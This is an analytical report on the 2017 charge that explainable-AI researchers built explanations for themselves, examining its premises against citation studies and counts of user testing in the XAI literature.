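# The charge that explainable AI researchers built explanations for themselves

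## What the charge says and where it came from

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the behaviour or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems need such methods because nobody writes down the rules they follow. A neural network that sorts medical scans or loan applications adjusts an enormous number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples. Its builders can measure how often it is right but can't easily tell why it gave a particular answer, so people call it a black box. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) traces the problem to engineers who kept tweaking whichever networks did best, as practical results ran ahead of theory. The problem hardly matters when a system recommends films, but it matters a good deal when one helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or the police pick out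 a suspect, because somebody then has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne claimed that most explainable AI (XAI) researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They described this claim ("the charge", for short) with a phrase from a book about bad software, "the inmates running the asylum". The phrase became well known, but the argument behind it is harder to state precisely.

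### Black boxes and the people who want reasons

People wanted explanations from AI systems before those systems were black boxes. From the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that drew conclusions by applying explicit rules to more or less readable symbols. Such a program could print a trace of its inference steps, and the trace became the basis for explaining its answers, according to the short history in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced-research agency. That history covers where the explanations came from but not who found them useful, so it is not evidence that expert systems were an earlier case of builders explaining things to builders, even though a trace is a record of the program's own machinery. Expert systems were expensive to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world. The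 machine-learning methods that displaced them construct their own internal representations, which work better but are harder to explain.

DARPA's August 2016 call offered substantial funding for a revival of the field. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) for prospective bidders, the agency said it expected eight to twelve teams, each on roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, to build systems that combine a more explainable model with an interface for explaining it. One further team, working on the psychology of explanation, would summarise existing theories for the builders and then turn them into a computational model that could predict whether an explanation would work. A major funder had therefore already planned for both psychology and tests on people a year before the charge.

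DARPA also specified its target, an end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and therefore needs to understand the rationale for them. One of its examples is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of the activities flagged by an algorithm deserve more resources, when the flags are often false alarms. Another is a test operator who must work out how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. An industry-day presentation that DARPA (2025) has posted expresses such a user's needs as questions to the machine, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

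In this report, an end user is anyone who acts on a system's output, such as an analyst, a loan officer or a doctor. A developer is anyone who builds, trains or maintains the model, including data scientists and machine-learning engineers, and wants to know why it goes wrong. An affected person is someone the system helps to make a decision about, such as a loan applicant, who may care less about the model than about what counted against them and whether they can contest it. An auditor checks the model against a standard, either from inside the organisation as a risk officer or from outside as a regulator. The explainee is whoever receives an explanation. Upol Ehsan, who studies human interaction with AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told MIT Technology Review that a cancer-diagnosing system should explain the same diagnosis very differently to an oncologist and to the patient.

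### Cooper's argument about software

The phrase about inmates comes from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, a 1999 book by Alan Cooper, a software developer who gave up programming in 1992 to work on making products easier to use. Cooper argued that software is so often maddening because companies let the people who write it decide how it behaves.

A review of the book in *IEEE Micro*, *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (2000), explains the mechanism well. Programming is hard, so programmers simplify their work wherever they can. Eventually they have to choose between an interface that mirrors the user's view of the task and one that mirrors the program's inner workings, and they choose the second because it is easier to develop. Because they understand the result, they can't see what confuses everybody else. They do try to put themselves in the user's place, but they have no clear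 picture of an actual user, and the user they imagine looks and acts like a programmer.

In the foreword to the second edition of *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, Cooper (2004) apologises to any programmers who took offence. He does not blame them, because executives had assumed that design was a programming problem and handed it to programmers, whose training and schedules kept them from succeeding at it. He also recalls telling more than 2,500 engineers at a conference in 1999 that the "inmates are running the asylum, and you are the inmates", and receiving a standing ovation from them an hour later. For audiences who disliked the asylum metaphor, Cooper (1999), in the summary of a keynote also called *The Inmates are Running the Asylum*, offered a milder comparison to building contractors telling the architects where to put the windows.

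Another claim is about programmers' temperament. In a chapter he says he wrote with tongue in cheek, Cooper (2004) calls programmers *Homo logicus* and says they trade simplicity for control and success for understanding. Atwood's *The Rise and Fall of Homo Logicus* reproduces his example, the "Find File" function in Windows 95, which let people choose which part of the disk to search, what type of file to look for, and whether to search by name or contents. Programmers enjoy having these options because a little effort up front makes the search faster, but everyone else sees more boxes to fill in wrongly and would happily wait an extra minute to avoid having to know how searching works.

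Cooper bases these traits on his own observations from years in the trade, not on an experiment. A critic of XAI could still find them appealing, because people who accept failure in order to understand a machine are the kind who might mistake a good account of a model for a good answer to a loan officer.

### The workshop paper and the survey behind it

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) applied Cooper's argument to AI in *Explainable AI*. They wrote the paper for a workshop on XAI at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so they were addressing the people they criticised. They also counted themselves among those people. Miller and Sonenberg work in computing (Howe is in psychology), and they write in the abstract of "us as AI researchers". They argue that the experts who understand complex models best should not decide alone what makes a good explanation.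 They want researchers to base models of explanation on what is known about how people explain things to each other, and to evaluate those models with data from studies of human behaviour.

The paper opens with a passage from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who observed in 1990 that "to explain" is a three-place predicate: "Someone explains something to someone." Hilton contrasts it with words such as "attribution" and "perception". A person can attribute a flood to a burst pipe without telling anyone, but explaining the flood requires a listener, and what counts as a good explanation depends on what that listener already knows and finds puzzling. An explanation with no listener in mind is therefore incomplete.

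In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot. That explanation is true, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since being hot would account for either. Miller's later talk *Explainable AI* (2020) borrows a better illustration from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to the brake, and a civic planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. All four may be right, and each answers a different person's question.

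The workshop paper is only a few pages long and refers readers to a much longer survey by Miller, who co-wrote it. That survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew from them four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than the complete list, and the explainer selects those causes with some bias. Causes satisfy them better than probabilities do. Explanation is also social, a transfer of knowledge that the explainer fits to what he or she thinks the explainee believes.

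The survey also contains the most quotable version of the charge. According to its abstract, most XAI work "uses only the researchers' intuition" of what a good explanation is. The introduction softens this to "seems to use". The difference matters a little because anyone can check a paper's references for psychology, but the claim that its authors relied only on intuition is a guess about how they worked.

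### The argument in premises

Miller and colleagues never set their argument out in steps. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Whether an explanation is good depends on its explainee.
2. The intended explainees are mostly not AI researchers.
3. Researchers decided what counts as good without drawing on research into human explanation.
4. They seldom tested the result on people.
5. What suits researchers tends not to suit others.

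Conclusion: XAI is likely to fail its intended users.

6. The remedy is social science and human testing.

Hilton's point that "explain" is a three-place verb (someone explains something to someone) supports premise 1, which is probably the safest of the six. The premise comes in degrees, though, and DARPA accepted only a coarse version. In its answers to bidders, DARPA described the user as an expert in the problem domain but not in AI, yet said that explanations need no tailoring to how much a given user knows. When asked whether the goodness of an explanation depends on what the human knows and accepts as true, DARPA answered no. This doesn't undermine the charge, which requires only a difference between people who build models and people who don't.

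The workshop paper gives little argument for premise 2, about who the explainees are. It refers to "the intended users" without saying who intended them. The premise is secure for work under the DARPA programme, because the funder named its user, but it is less obvious for XAI as a whole. Miller himself lists debugging machine-learning models among the applications of explanation, alongside medical decisions and the behaviour of autonomous agents, and a person who debugs a model is a developer. If developers make up a large share of the intended explainees, the argument is weaker, because a researcher's taste may be a decent guide to what developers want.

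The claims that researchers ignored the study of human explanation (premise 3) and rarely ran tests on people (premise 4) are factual claims about the literature. For both, Miller and colleagues rely on a quick scan of 23 articles from the workshop's reading list and their impression of other papers they had read. One of their examples shows why the two premises need separate treatment. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. Their paper cited no research on human explanation that met the scan's criteria, so premise 3 is true of them. But they had learned how people judge explanations in their field through a series of experiments with human subjects, so the survey's slogan is wrong to say they relied on intuition alone.

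The argument depends most on premise 5, that what suits researchers tends not to suit others, yet this premise has the least evidence. Without it, the facts about references and tests show only that nobody knows whether the explanations work for outsiders, not that they fail, since a method can turn out well by good sense or by luck. To conclude that the explanations probably fail, Miller and colleagues need researchers' judgement to be wrong in a particular direction, and for this they rely on Cooper. Miller says outright that those who understand decision-making models best are not well placed to judge how useful an explanation is to a lay user. He presents this as Cooper's phenomenon, without an experiment of his own on XAI researchers.

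Part of the analogy carries over rather well. Cooper's programmers preferred the interface that mirrored the program's workings because it was the one nearest to hand, and an XAI researcher is arguably in the same position, with the model's internals on the screen and the loan officer elsewhere. The analogy is weaker in other respects. Cooper was writing about deadlines and products on sale, while much of XAI in 2017 consisted of research papers that no customer had to live with. His users were also plainly different from his programmers, whereas some of XAI's explainees have the same training as the people who write the methods. Premise 5 may still be true, but it needs evidence about explanations, and Cooper's evidence is about file searches and alarm clocks.

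The remedy in premise 6 has two parts, testing explanations on people and drawing on social science, and either can be adopted without the other. Ribeiro and his co-authors, for example, ran experiments with people without using the social science. Miller and colleagues reply that many researchers can't develop their own account of how people judge explanations, and that existing theory is a sound place for them to start. This is sensible advice, but it makes the literature look more like a shortcut than a necessity.

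Miller and colleagues also differ from Cooper, whose title they borrowed, on the remedy. Cooper wanted designers to settle how a product behaves before anyone writes code, and he had limited patience for testing afterwards. In the 2004 foreword he reports with approval that one of the world's largest technology companies had stopped all post-development usability testing and put its effort into design beforehand. Miller and colleagues want both research beforehand and testing afterwards. Cooper would also have taken decisions away from programmers and given them to interaction designers. In their workshop paper, Miller and colleagues instead ask AI researchers to read psychology and collaborate with psychologists. They end by hoping to reduce the risk that "only" the inmates are in charge, which implies that AI researchers would keep some control.

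### A warning or a verdict

People who repeat the phrase may mean it as a warning about a risk that XAI researchers should guard against or, more strongly, as a verdict that most XAI work is useless to anybody outside the field. The 2017 paper has sentences that support each reading, sometimes side by side.

The abstract supports the weak reading when it says that explainable AI "risks a similar fate" to badly designed software and, more mildly, that the field is "more likely to succeed if" researchers take up work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The closing hope of reducing a risk also supports this reading. The strong reading draws on the abstract's statement that "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves", and on the introduction's statement that leaving the decisions to the model experts is "likely to result in failure in many cases".

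Later restatements tend to put the charge strongly. The following year, a workshop in Melbourne announced a talk in which Miller would demonstrate that most XAI work "is ignorant of the social sciences" (the workshop's papers are collected in Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*). By 2020 the press had mostly dropped the qualifications. MIT Technology Review explained that machine-learning researchers had dominated the first wave of XAI, and quoted Miller: "The inmates are running the asylum."

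However, even the harshest sentences from 2017 don't go as far as the verdict. Explanations that researchers build for themselves may still be useful to others, and "in many cases" does not mean "in most". The weak reading needs only the first four premises. If explanations depend on their audience, most of that audience is outside the field, and nobody has consulted either the relevant research or the audience, then there is a real risk that the explanations will not suit the people they are meant for. The strong reading also needs premise 5 to hold almost without exception.

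The concessions in the workshop paper fit the weak reading much better. Miller and colleagues call their title tongue-in-cheek, though they insist that the parallels with Cooper are real. They describe their scan as illustrative and far from comprehensive. They deny that it shows a shortage of excellent research on XAI, and single out the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin as remarkable. They also accept pictures as explanations, provided they follow the ordinary rules of conversation, such as giving no more than the listener needs. For some simple models, they say, showing all the causes at once may be better than selecting a few.

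Their largest concession is that not every XAI paper needs a human experiment. They consider proxy studies, which score an explanation by some measurable stand-in for human judgement, a valid way to evaluate models of explanation, especially early in development. They also think purely computational problems are worth solving. Three years later, in slides addressed to "Fellow inmates", Miller still asked only for validation on human behaviour "at some point". This makes the charge fairer but harder to prove. A single paper without human subjects is not at fault, since its authors can always say that the tests will come later. The fault, if there is one, lies in the literature as a whole, where the tests are repeatedly put off.

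## Whether XAI papers drew on psychology and philosophy

According to premise 3, XAI researchers decided what makes an explanation good without drawing on research into human explanation. Miller and colleagues' main evidence for this is their scan of the workshop's reading list.

### The 2017 scan

The workshop's organisers had asked people to send in related papers and posted the resulting list on the workshop's website. Miller and colleagues used the list as it stood on 16 May 2017, when it had 23 items. They chose it because the XAI community had compiled it, which made it a fair guide to what that community found relevant, and because they had contributed nothing to it themselves. They excluded the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's survey of cognitive-science research on explanation, since it belongs to the literature they wanted XAI researchers to read. They also excluded five others they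 judged off topic, which left 17.

They then gave each paper a "data-driven" score of 0, 1 or 2. To score 1, a paper had to cite at least one work that met all of these conditions:

- Human explanation, or the way people attribute causes, is one of the cited work's main topics.
- The cited work supports its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour.
- The cited work appeared outside computer science, or it appeared in a computer-science venue but added to the understanding of explanation in general, beyond AI.

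A score of 2 required such a citation, and the citing paper itself also had to include an algorithm, derived from social-science data, that generates explanations automatically. Everything else scored 0.

The paper's appendix lists the scores. Of the 17 on-topic papers, eleven scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The last got a question mark because Miller and colleagues could not find a copy of a 1982 article it cited. A score of 2 also requires a qualifying citation, so five papers cited relevant research. Miller and colleagues report four in the text, a small error that favours the charge.

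The single score of 2 is a bigger problem. It went to a 2005 article by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt on explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique in which a program solves a new problem by recalling similar old ones. The appendix marks this article as a survey and exempts it from the scan's other criterion, testing on people, because surveys present no algorithm to evaluate. But a paper needs an algorithm to score 2. The only other 2 on the list went to a paper on how machines can learn concepts. Miller and colleagues had judged that paper off topic, and a paper that isn't about explanation seems unlikely to contain a method for generating explanations. This time a correction would help the charge, since the number of XAI papers on the list that built an algorithm on social science may well be zero.

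Excluding the unclear paper, 5 of the 16 on-topic papers (31%) cited qualifying research. Most of the papers in the sample therefore ignored the experimental literature, as the premise says, but the sample is too small to show whether most papers in the field did. Even if the 16 papers had been drawn at random from the field, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) would run from about 14% to 56%.

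The papers weren't a random sample, either. People sent in papers they thought the workshop's participants should see, including a psychology survey, so the list may lean towards researchers already interested in human explanation. Some teams also appear more than once. Kambhampati's group, which works on explaining the plans of robots and other planning systems, wrote two of the five citing papers. Cassens and Aamodt co-wrote two more, and the fifth is a position paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Counting teams instead of papers gives 3 out of 14, or 21%.

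Some of the papers also predate the recent revival of XAI, which is what the charge is about. The sixteen on-topic papers run from 1991, when expert systems were still current, to 2017, and only twelve date from 2014 or later. Three of those twelve cite qualifying research, and two of the three come from Kambhampati's group. Miller and colleagues called their scan illustrative, and it can't support a stronger claim.

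### What the criterion rewards

Miller and colleagues say their scan checked whether papers built on philosophy, psychology, cognitive science or human factors. Their scoring rule doesn't quite measure this, because its second condition requires experiments, which philosophers seldom run. An XAI paper that based its entire algorithm on the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 essay "Contrastive Explanation", for example, would have scored 0. Lipton argued that it is often easier to explain why one thing happened rather than another than to give a full account of its causes, since only the differences between the two cases matter. Miller and colleagues rely on this argument in the same workshop paper, when they discuss what may be the most important finding they have to offer.

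The rule has a reasonable defence, which is that some well-known theories of explanation are out of date. Miller and colleagues warn XAI researchers away from two of them. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 theory holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws. In Kelley's 1967 covariation model, people find the cause of an event by noticing what varies along with it. Both still appeared in XAI papers, although specialists had moved on to other theories. A rule that rewarded every citation to philosophy would have given a point to any paper that cited Hempel. Requiring experiments excludes Hempel, but it also excludes Lipton, and it does not exclude experimental psychology that later work has overturned.

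The rule is also unclear about computer science. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, wanted to apply the scan's criteria to a far larger set of papers, but postponed this criterion because they could not tell which computer-science citations should count. If one team studies how people understand a certain kind of explanation, and a second team builds on its method without citing any psychologists, the second team has arguably drawn on research into human explanation indirectly, but it would probably score 0.

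In another respect the rule is lenient, because a single qualifying reference earns a score of 1, even if it appears in the opening paragraph beside a remark that explanation matters to people. The scan counts a certain kind of citation, which is an imperfect measure of the influence that premise 3 is about. It may have missed some researchers who thought hard about human explanation and credited others who hadn't.

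### Separate communities

Within a year, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, published a much larger study. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) started from 289 core papers on explanation, pruned from 104 that the researchers already knew and another 261 that they found by keyword search. It then mapped the core papers and 12,412 papers that cite them as a network, in which two bodies of work sit close together when many later papers cite both.

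The network fell into 28 clusters. AI and machine learning work on explaining models formed one region, and HCI work on making systems intelligible formed another, with relatively few links between them. The psychology of explanation was in a separate region, next to research on causality. Abdul and colleagues concluded that explainable AI "does not appear to be strongly informed by Cognitive Psychology". Their analysis supports premise 3 rather better than the scan does, because it draws on hundreds of times as many papers and comes from people who had no part in the workshop paper.

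Interpretable machine learning was also poorly connected in the network to earlier AI work on explaining expert systems and Bayesian networks, which its researchers could hardly have considered outside their field. This complicates the charge, because neglecting their own predecessors as well as the psychologists looks more like the ordinary insularity of a fast-growing field than a preference for explanations that suit builders.

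HCI researchers did little better. Abdul and colleagues found that work on interaction design is also far removed from cognitive psychology. They suggest that designers have gaps in their knowledge or that the theories are hard to apply. Cooper wanted to put interaction designers in charge, so if even they don't read the psychology of explanation, failing to read it is weak evidence that researchers are building explanations for themselves.

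The study's map shows how close clusters of papers are to each other, but not how many XAI papers cite psychology. Abdul and colleagues set the boundaries between clusters largely by eye, though a separate algorithm gave similar groups. They admit that their hand-picked papers may have biased the result, and that they had yet to analyse theories from philosophy and the social sciences. Their first search missed papers on the psychology of explanation, so they added them later. This probably strengthens the finding, if anything, because psychology remained at a distance even with those papers included.

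The split between the communities seems to have lasted. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, describe machine-learning researchers who favour technical methods that suit engineers, and HCI researchers whose approach owes more to the social and information sciences. The first group talks about "explainability", while the second prefers "intelligibility", which it defines by the information a system can give users about itself. Pinto and Paquette suspect that the groups want much the same thing and talk past each other. Their position paper has no count of its own, but it traces the term XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues about a military training simulation. That paper was on the 2017 reading list and scored 0.

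*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) suggests that even researchers who work with users draw little on psychology, so the separation between the two communities probably doesn't just mean that those who write algorithms leave the psychology to them. It analyses the citations in 97 papers from leading HCI and AI conferences, all of which tested explanations on human subjects. Methods for explaining models, recommender systems and the European Union's data-protection law were prominent among the cited topics, but only a few of the cited works concerned cognition. It concludes that these user studies "incorporate hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences". On the whole, then, premise 3 applied even to researchers who had done the user testing that, according to premise 4, researchers don't do.

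### What computer scientists cite

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) is the best source on which titles XAI researchers cite. Jacovi assembled 5,199 XAI papers up to the end of 2022. He began with a keyword search, added papers from other researchers' curated lists, and then followed citations until he found no new papers. He took each paper's field from an academic database, which let him examine what XAI papers in computer science cite from philosophy or psychology.

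Ten works account for 32% of all citations from computer-science XAI to philosophy. Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" is the most cited, with 6.4%, so computer scientists had found the essay that the 2017 criterion would not have counted. But the label "philosophy" fits some of the ten only loosely. Three are books on causal statistics, the study of how to infer causes from data, and together they receive 12.2%. Another is experimental psychology, a paper by Hilton and Slugoski on how people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. Four works on the philosophy of explanation receive 13.8%, including 3.5% for the essay by Hempel and Oppenheim that Miller and colleagues had advised people to avoid.

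Citations to psychology are far more scattered, and the ten most-cited works account for under 7% of them. Four of those ten are about human explanation, including Hilton's article on explanation as conversation and the Lombrozo survey that Miller and colleagues had set aside. Two others are technical papers on explaining neural networks that the database misfiled as psychology. Jacovi got a noticeably different list when he looked at XAI papers from within psychology. It includes Bertram Malle's book on how people explain behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions, which is not among the computer scientists' ten. Miller and colleagues had recommended that book in 2017 as a solid foundation for explaining systems that act on goals.

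Miller's own survey is in a third list, the ten computer-science works that computer-science XAI papers cite most. The database classes it as computer science, although it reviews philosophy and psychology. It has 0.4% of the citations in that category, while the leading paper, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, has 1.4%. The survey's place among the standard technical papers within about five years is the clearest sign that XAI researchers listened.

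However, it also makes the other figures harder to interpret. A computer scientist who learned about contrastive explanation from Miller, and who cites only him, adds nothing to the totals for psychology or philosophy. That researcher might not have earned a point under the 2017 criterion either, since a survey only reports other people's experiments. He or she has still drawn on social science at second hand, but most of the available counts would not include this.

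Jacovi's percentages are shares of citations, so Lipton could lead with 6.4% even if only one XAI paper in fifty cited any philosophy. The percentages therefore can't confirm or correct the 31% from 2017, which was a share of papers.

### Citing a theory and using it

Even an accurate citation count doesn't show how papers used the works they cited. Some use a theory to frame a project. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) presents Miller's account of explanation as "a conceptual bridge" between XAI and how humanities scholars negotiate an interpretation. That is a sensible point about art history, but it doesn't by itself determine what any explanation will look like.

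Others take advice from it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that the explanations in its experiment were written to follow Miller's conclusions, which it summarises as a need for explanations to be conversational, contrastive and useful. These guidelines are broad enough that two teams could follow them and produce quite different explanations.

A third group builds each technique around a particular finding. *Selective Explanations* (2023), for example, addresses selection, the habit of citing only one or two causes, because existing XAI techniques had left it out. It also credits Miller's survey with inspiring several other families of technique. Some answer contrastive questions, and others let the user interact with the explanation, reflecting the finding that explanation is social. This work comes much closer to a score of 2 than anything on topic in the 2017 list, although the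 credit comes from authors who admire the survey, not from a count.

XAI papers can draw on a theory and still misapply it, as some have with contrastive explanation. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is what they expected instead. XAI researchers often treat an answer to this question as the same thing as a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) objects to this confusion. The difference hardly matters when a system can only grant or refuse a loan, because an applicant who asks why it refused can only have approval in mind. But when a system recommends one of six treatments and a doctor expected a different one, an algorithm that picks its foil by finding the nearest case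 in another category may compare the recommendation with a treatment the doctor never considered. The resulting explanation is contrastive in form, and a paper can cite Lipton and Miller in support of it, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question.

In principle, researchers could test precisely whether an existing XAI method produces contrastive explanations. After the survey, Miller proposed a formal definition of contrastive explanation that would allow such a test. It uses structural equation models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on others, so that one can calculate what would have happened if something had been different. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) treats whether existing methods meet the definition as an open question. Six years after the charge, the definition itself still needed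 repair. Miller built it on an earlier account of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which gives counterintuitive answers in many standard examples, and his version inherits those problems and makes some of them worse.

Researchers can also reach a theory's conclusions without having read it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) compares the history of XAI with that of the philosophy of science. The rule-based explanations of early expert systems resemble the deductions Hempel and Oppenheim described. Philosophers and XAI researchers both later moved towards statistical explanation and recognised that a good explanation depends partly on who needs it and why. According to Mattioli and colleagues, they did so independently, and hardly anyone had connected the two discussions.

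If they are right, premise 3 is true of philosophy but less damaging than it seems. Researchers who work out for themselves that explanations depend on their audience have lost some time, but they haven't necessarily gone wrong. The parallel is loose, though, because it covers the broad direction of two histories, while Miller's survey covers detailed findings, such as which of several causes people prefer to hear. A computer scientist is much less likely to discover those unaided.

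### Since 2017

Premise 3 describes the field in 2017 fairly well. The scan is too small to establish it, but the citation network and the references in the user studies also support it. Its wording is slightly too strong, because "without drawing on" suggests that nobody drew on psychology or philosophy, and a minority of authors plainly had. It is harder to say whether the premise is still true. Contrastive explanation has become a familiar term, and some techniques now draw partly on the survey. Jacovi also found that the proportion of XAI papers with authors from more than one field had grown steadily.

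The original workshop paper is less widely cited. Suh and colleagues picked out 253 papers for mentioning some kind of human evaluation, and only 11 of them cite it.

Recent work raises a different doubt about the premise, which assumes that researchers had settled on an idea of a good explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers contained a formal definition of what their explanations were supposed to achieve. That figure is approximate, because when they checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. An author can also have a clear aim without formalising it. Still, many researchers may have had no theory of good explanation, whether from psychology or from their own intuition.

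Suh and colleagues' main findings don't include a figure for references to psychology or philosophy. They planned to apply the data-driven criterion to their wider collection of papers but had not yet done so. No one else seems to have produced a figure for recent years or repeated the 2017 count on a random sample, so there is no trend to report. Nor does anyone seem to have sorted the many papers that cite Miller's survey by how they use it. The useful test would be whether a paper's method would have been different without the survey.

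## Whether explanations were tested on people

Premise 4 is that XAI researchers seldom tested their explanations on people. Published figures for the share of papers that report such tests range from under 1% to more than half, largely because the counts drew on different sets of papers. Premise 4 should still be easier to check than premise 3, since anyone who reads a paper can see whether it reports an experiment with human subjects.

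### The 2017 scores

As well as looking for citations, Miller and colleagues gave the papers on the workshop's reading list a "validation" score. A paper scored 1 if its own evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour, and 0 if it didn't. They exempted three of the 17 on-topic papers as surveys or position papers with no method to evaluate. Of the other 14, four (29%) scored 1.

Miller and colleagues concluded that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", and also that such experiments are rare. Four of the 14 papers in their sample reported such experiments, so "rare" is fair, but "not being undertaken" is an overstatement, especially as Miller and colleagues praise the experiments in one of the four, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. The sample has the weaknesses already described, and even a random sample of 14 papers would leave a 95% confidence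 interval of about 12% to 55% for the share of papers with such experiments.

Miller and colleagues don't mention it, but the appendix also shows that none of the four papers that used human data cited research that met the data-driven criterion. With so few papers, chance alone would produce this about three times in ten. Still, it fits a later finding by Rong and colleagues that researchers who test explanations on people draw very little on psychology.

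The criterion is looser than "tested on people" suggests, because a paper can meet it by using human data without showing anyone an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), for example, collects people's explanations of a model's mistakes and compares them with those that algorithms produce for the same mistakes. An algorithm can do well or badly in this comparison without anyone using its explanations.

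### Counts by people who read the papers

In 2021, Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The sample was not much bigger than the 2017 one. According to Suh and colleagues, 17 of the 25 papers (68%) had no user testing.

A much larger count comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched paper titles from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and reviewed the 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method. Their figures for the 312 are:

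- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing.
- 58% evaluated the explanations quantitatively.
- 22% included a user study.

Miller's survey says that most XAI work "uses only the researchers' intuition". Nauta and colleagues apply that phrase to anecdotal evaluation, which fits because the only person who has judged the explanation is the researcher who picked the examples. By that measure, the 33% figure supports Miller's claim for a third of papers, not for most of them.

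Intuition is also an unreliable way to judge explanations. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others on saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced a model's output. These maps can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any access to the model. A researcher who sees a bird's outline highlighted may well conclude that the model was relying on the bird.

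Evaluation improved over the period, mainly because researchers added measurements that a computer can make. The share of papers with only anecdotes fell, and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with a user study stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, so in its first three years the charge had no visible effect on how often researchers tested explanations on people.

Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts working in a real application, which is about 16 of the 312 papers, or 5%. That share is the relevant measure for tools meant for doctors or intelligence analysts, but it is too strict for tools meant for loan applicants, who are mostly lay people.

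Nauta and colleagues did not consider appendices, so their 22% would not count a user study that appeared only there. They also included no HCI conference. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations numerically, while HCI and visualisation researchers more often use human subjects. A sample that included HCI papers would therefore probably show more testing. But the narrower sample is arguably the right one for premise 4, because the charge is aimed at the people who devise the methods, and many of them publish at conferences like these twelve.

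Part of the appeal of counterfactual explanations ("with $1,000 more income, you would have got the loan") is that they are supposed to suit the way people think, so one would expect their inventors to test them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports that there were over 100 such methods and that 7% had been tested on users. That figure is probably too low for testing of any kind, because it seems to count only methods that researchers had compared with a rival method in a user study. Between a fifth and a quarter of the methods had been tested on users in some way, but most claims about what people find natural still rested on argument.

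The counts that cover user tests of any kind therefore range from about a fifth to a third, in quite different samples, so "seldom" is a reasonable description.

### Where the figure of 0.7% comes from

The most striking figure is in the title of the paper by Suh and colleagues, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian for three months and arrived at it in four steps:

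1. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" and "XAI". This gave 18,254 papers from the past decade, after they had excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English.
2. They repeated the search with an extra condition, that the title or abstract must also contain a phrase suggesting human evaluation. This left 253 papers.
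3. They read the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. Three people scored each of the 237 for whether it tested its explanations on people. They found that 128 did and 109 did not.

Suh and colleagues take the 0.7% figure (128 of 18,254) to show that the field is "nearly entirely devoid of empirical evidence" for its main claim.

Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The calculation counts each of them as having no human test solely because its title and abstract contained no matching phrase. A match needed "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" just before one of these words: "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview" (with variant endings for some of them). Neither "study" nor "participants" is among them, so an abstract that reports "a user study with 60 participants" would not match, although that is probably the most common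 way to describe such a test. A paper that mentions its experiment only in the main text would not match either.

So at least 0.7% of the papers (128 of 18,254) tested explanations on people, but this figure gives almost no indication of how many more did. Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, and reply that even if their search had missed nine tested papers in every ten, the share would only be 7%. However, their data don't rule out a larger error. They could have estimated the error by reading a random sample of the papers that the second search left out, and a couple of hundred would have been enough to tell 1% from 20%.

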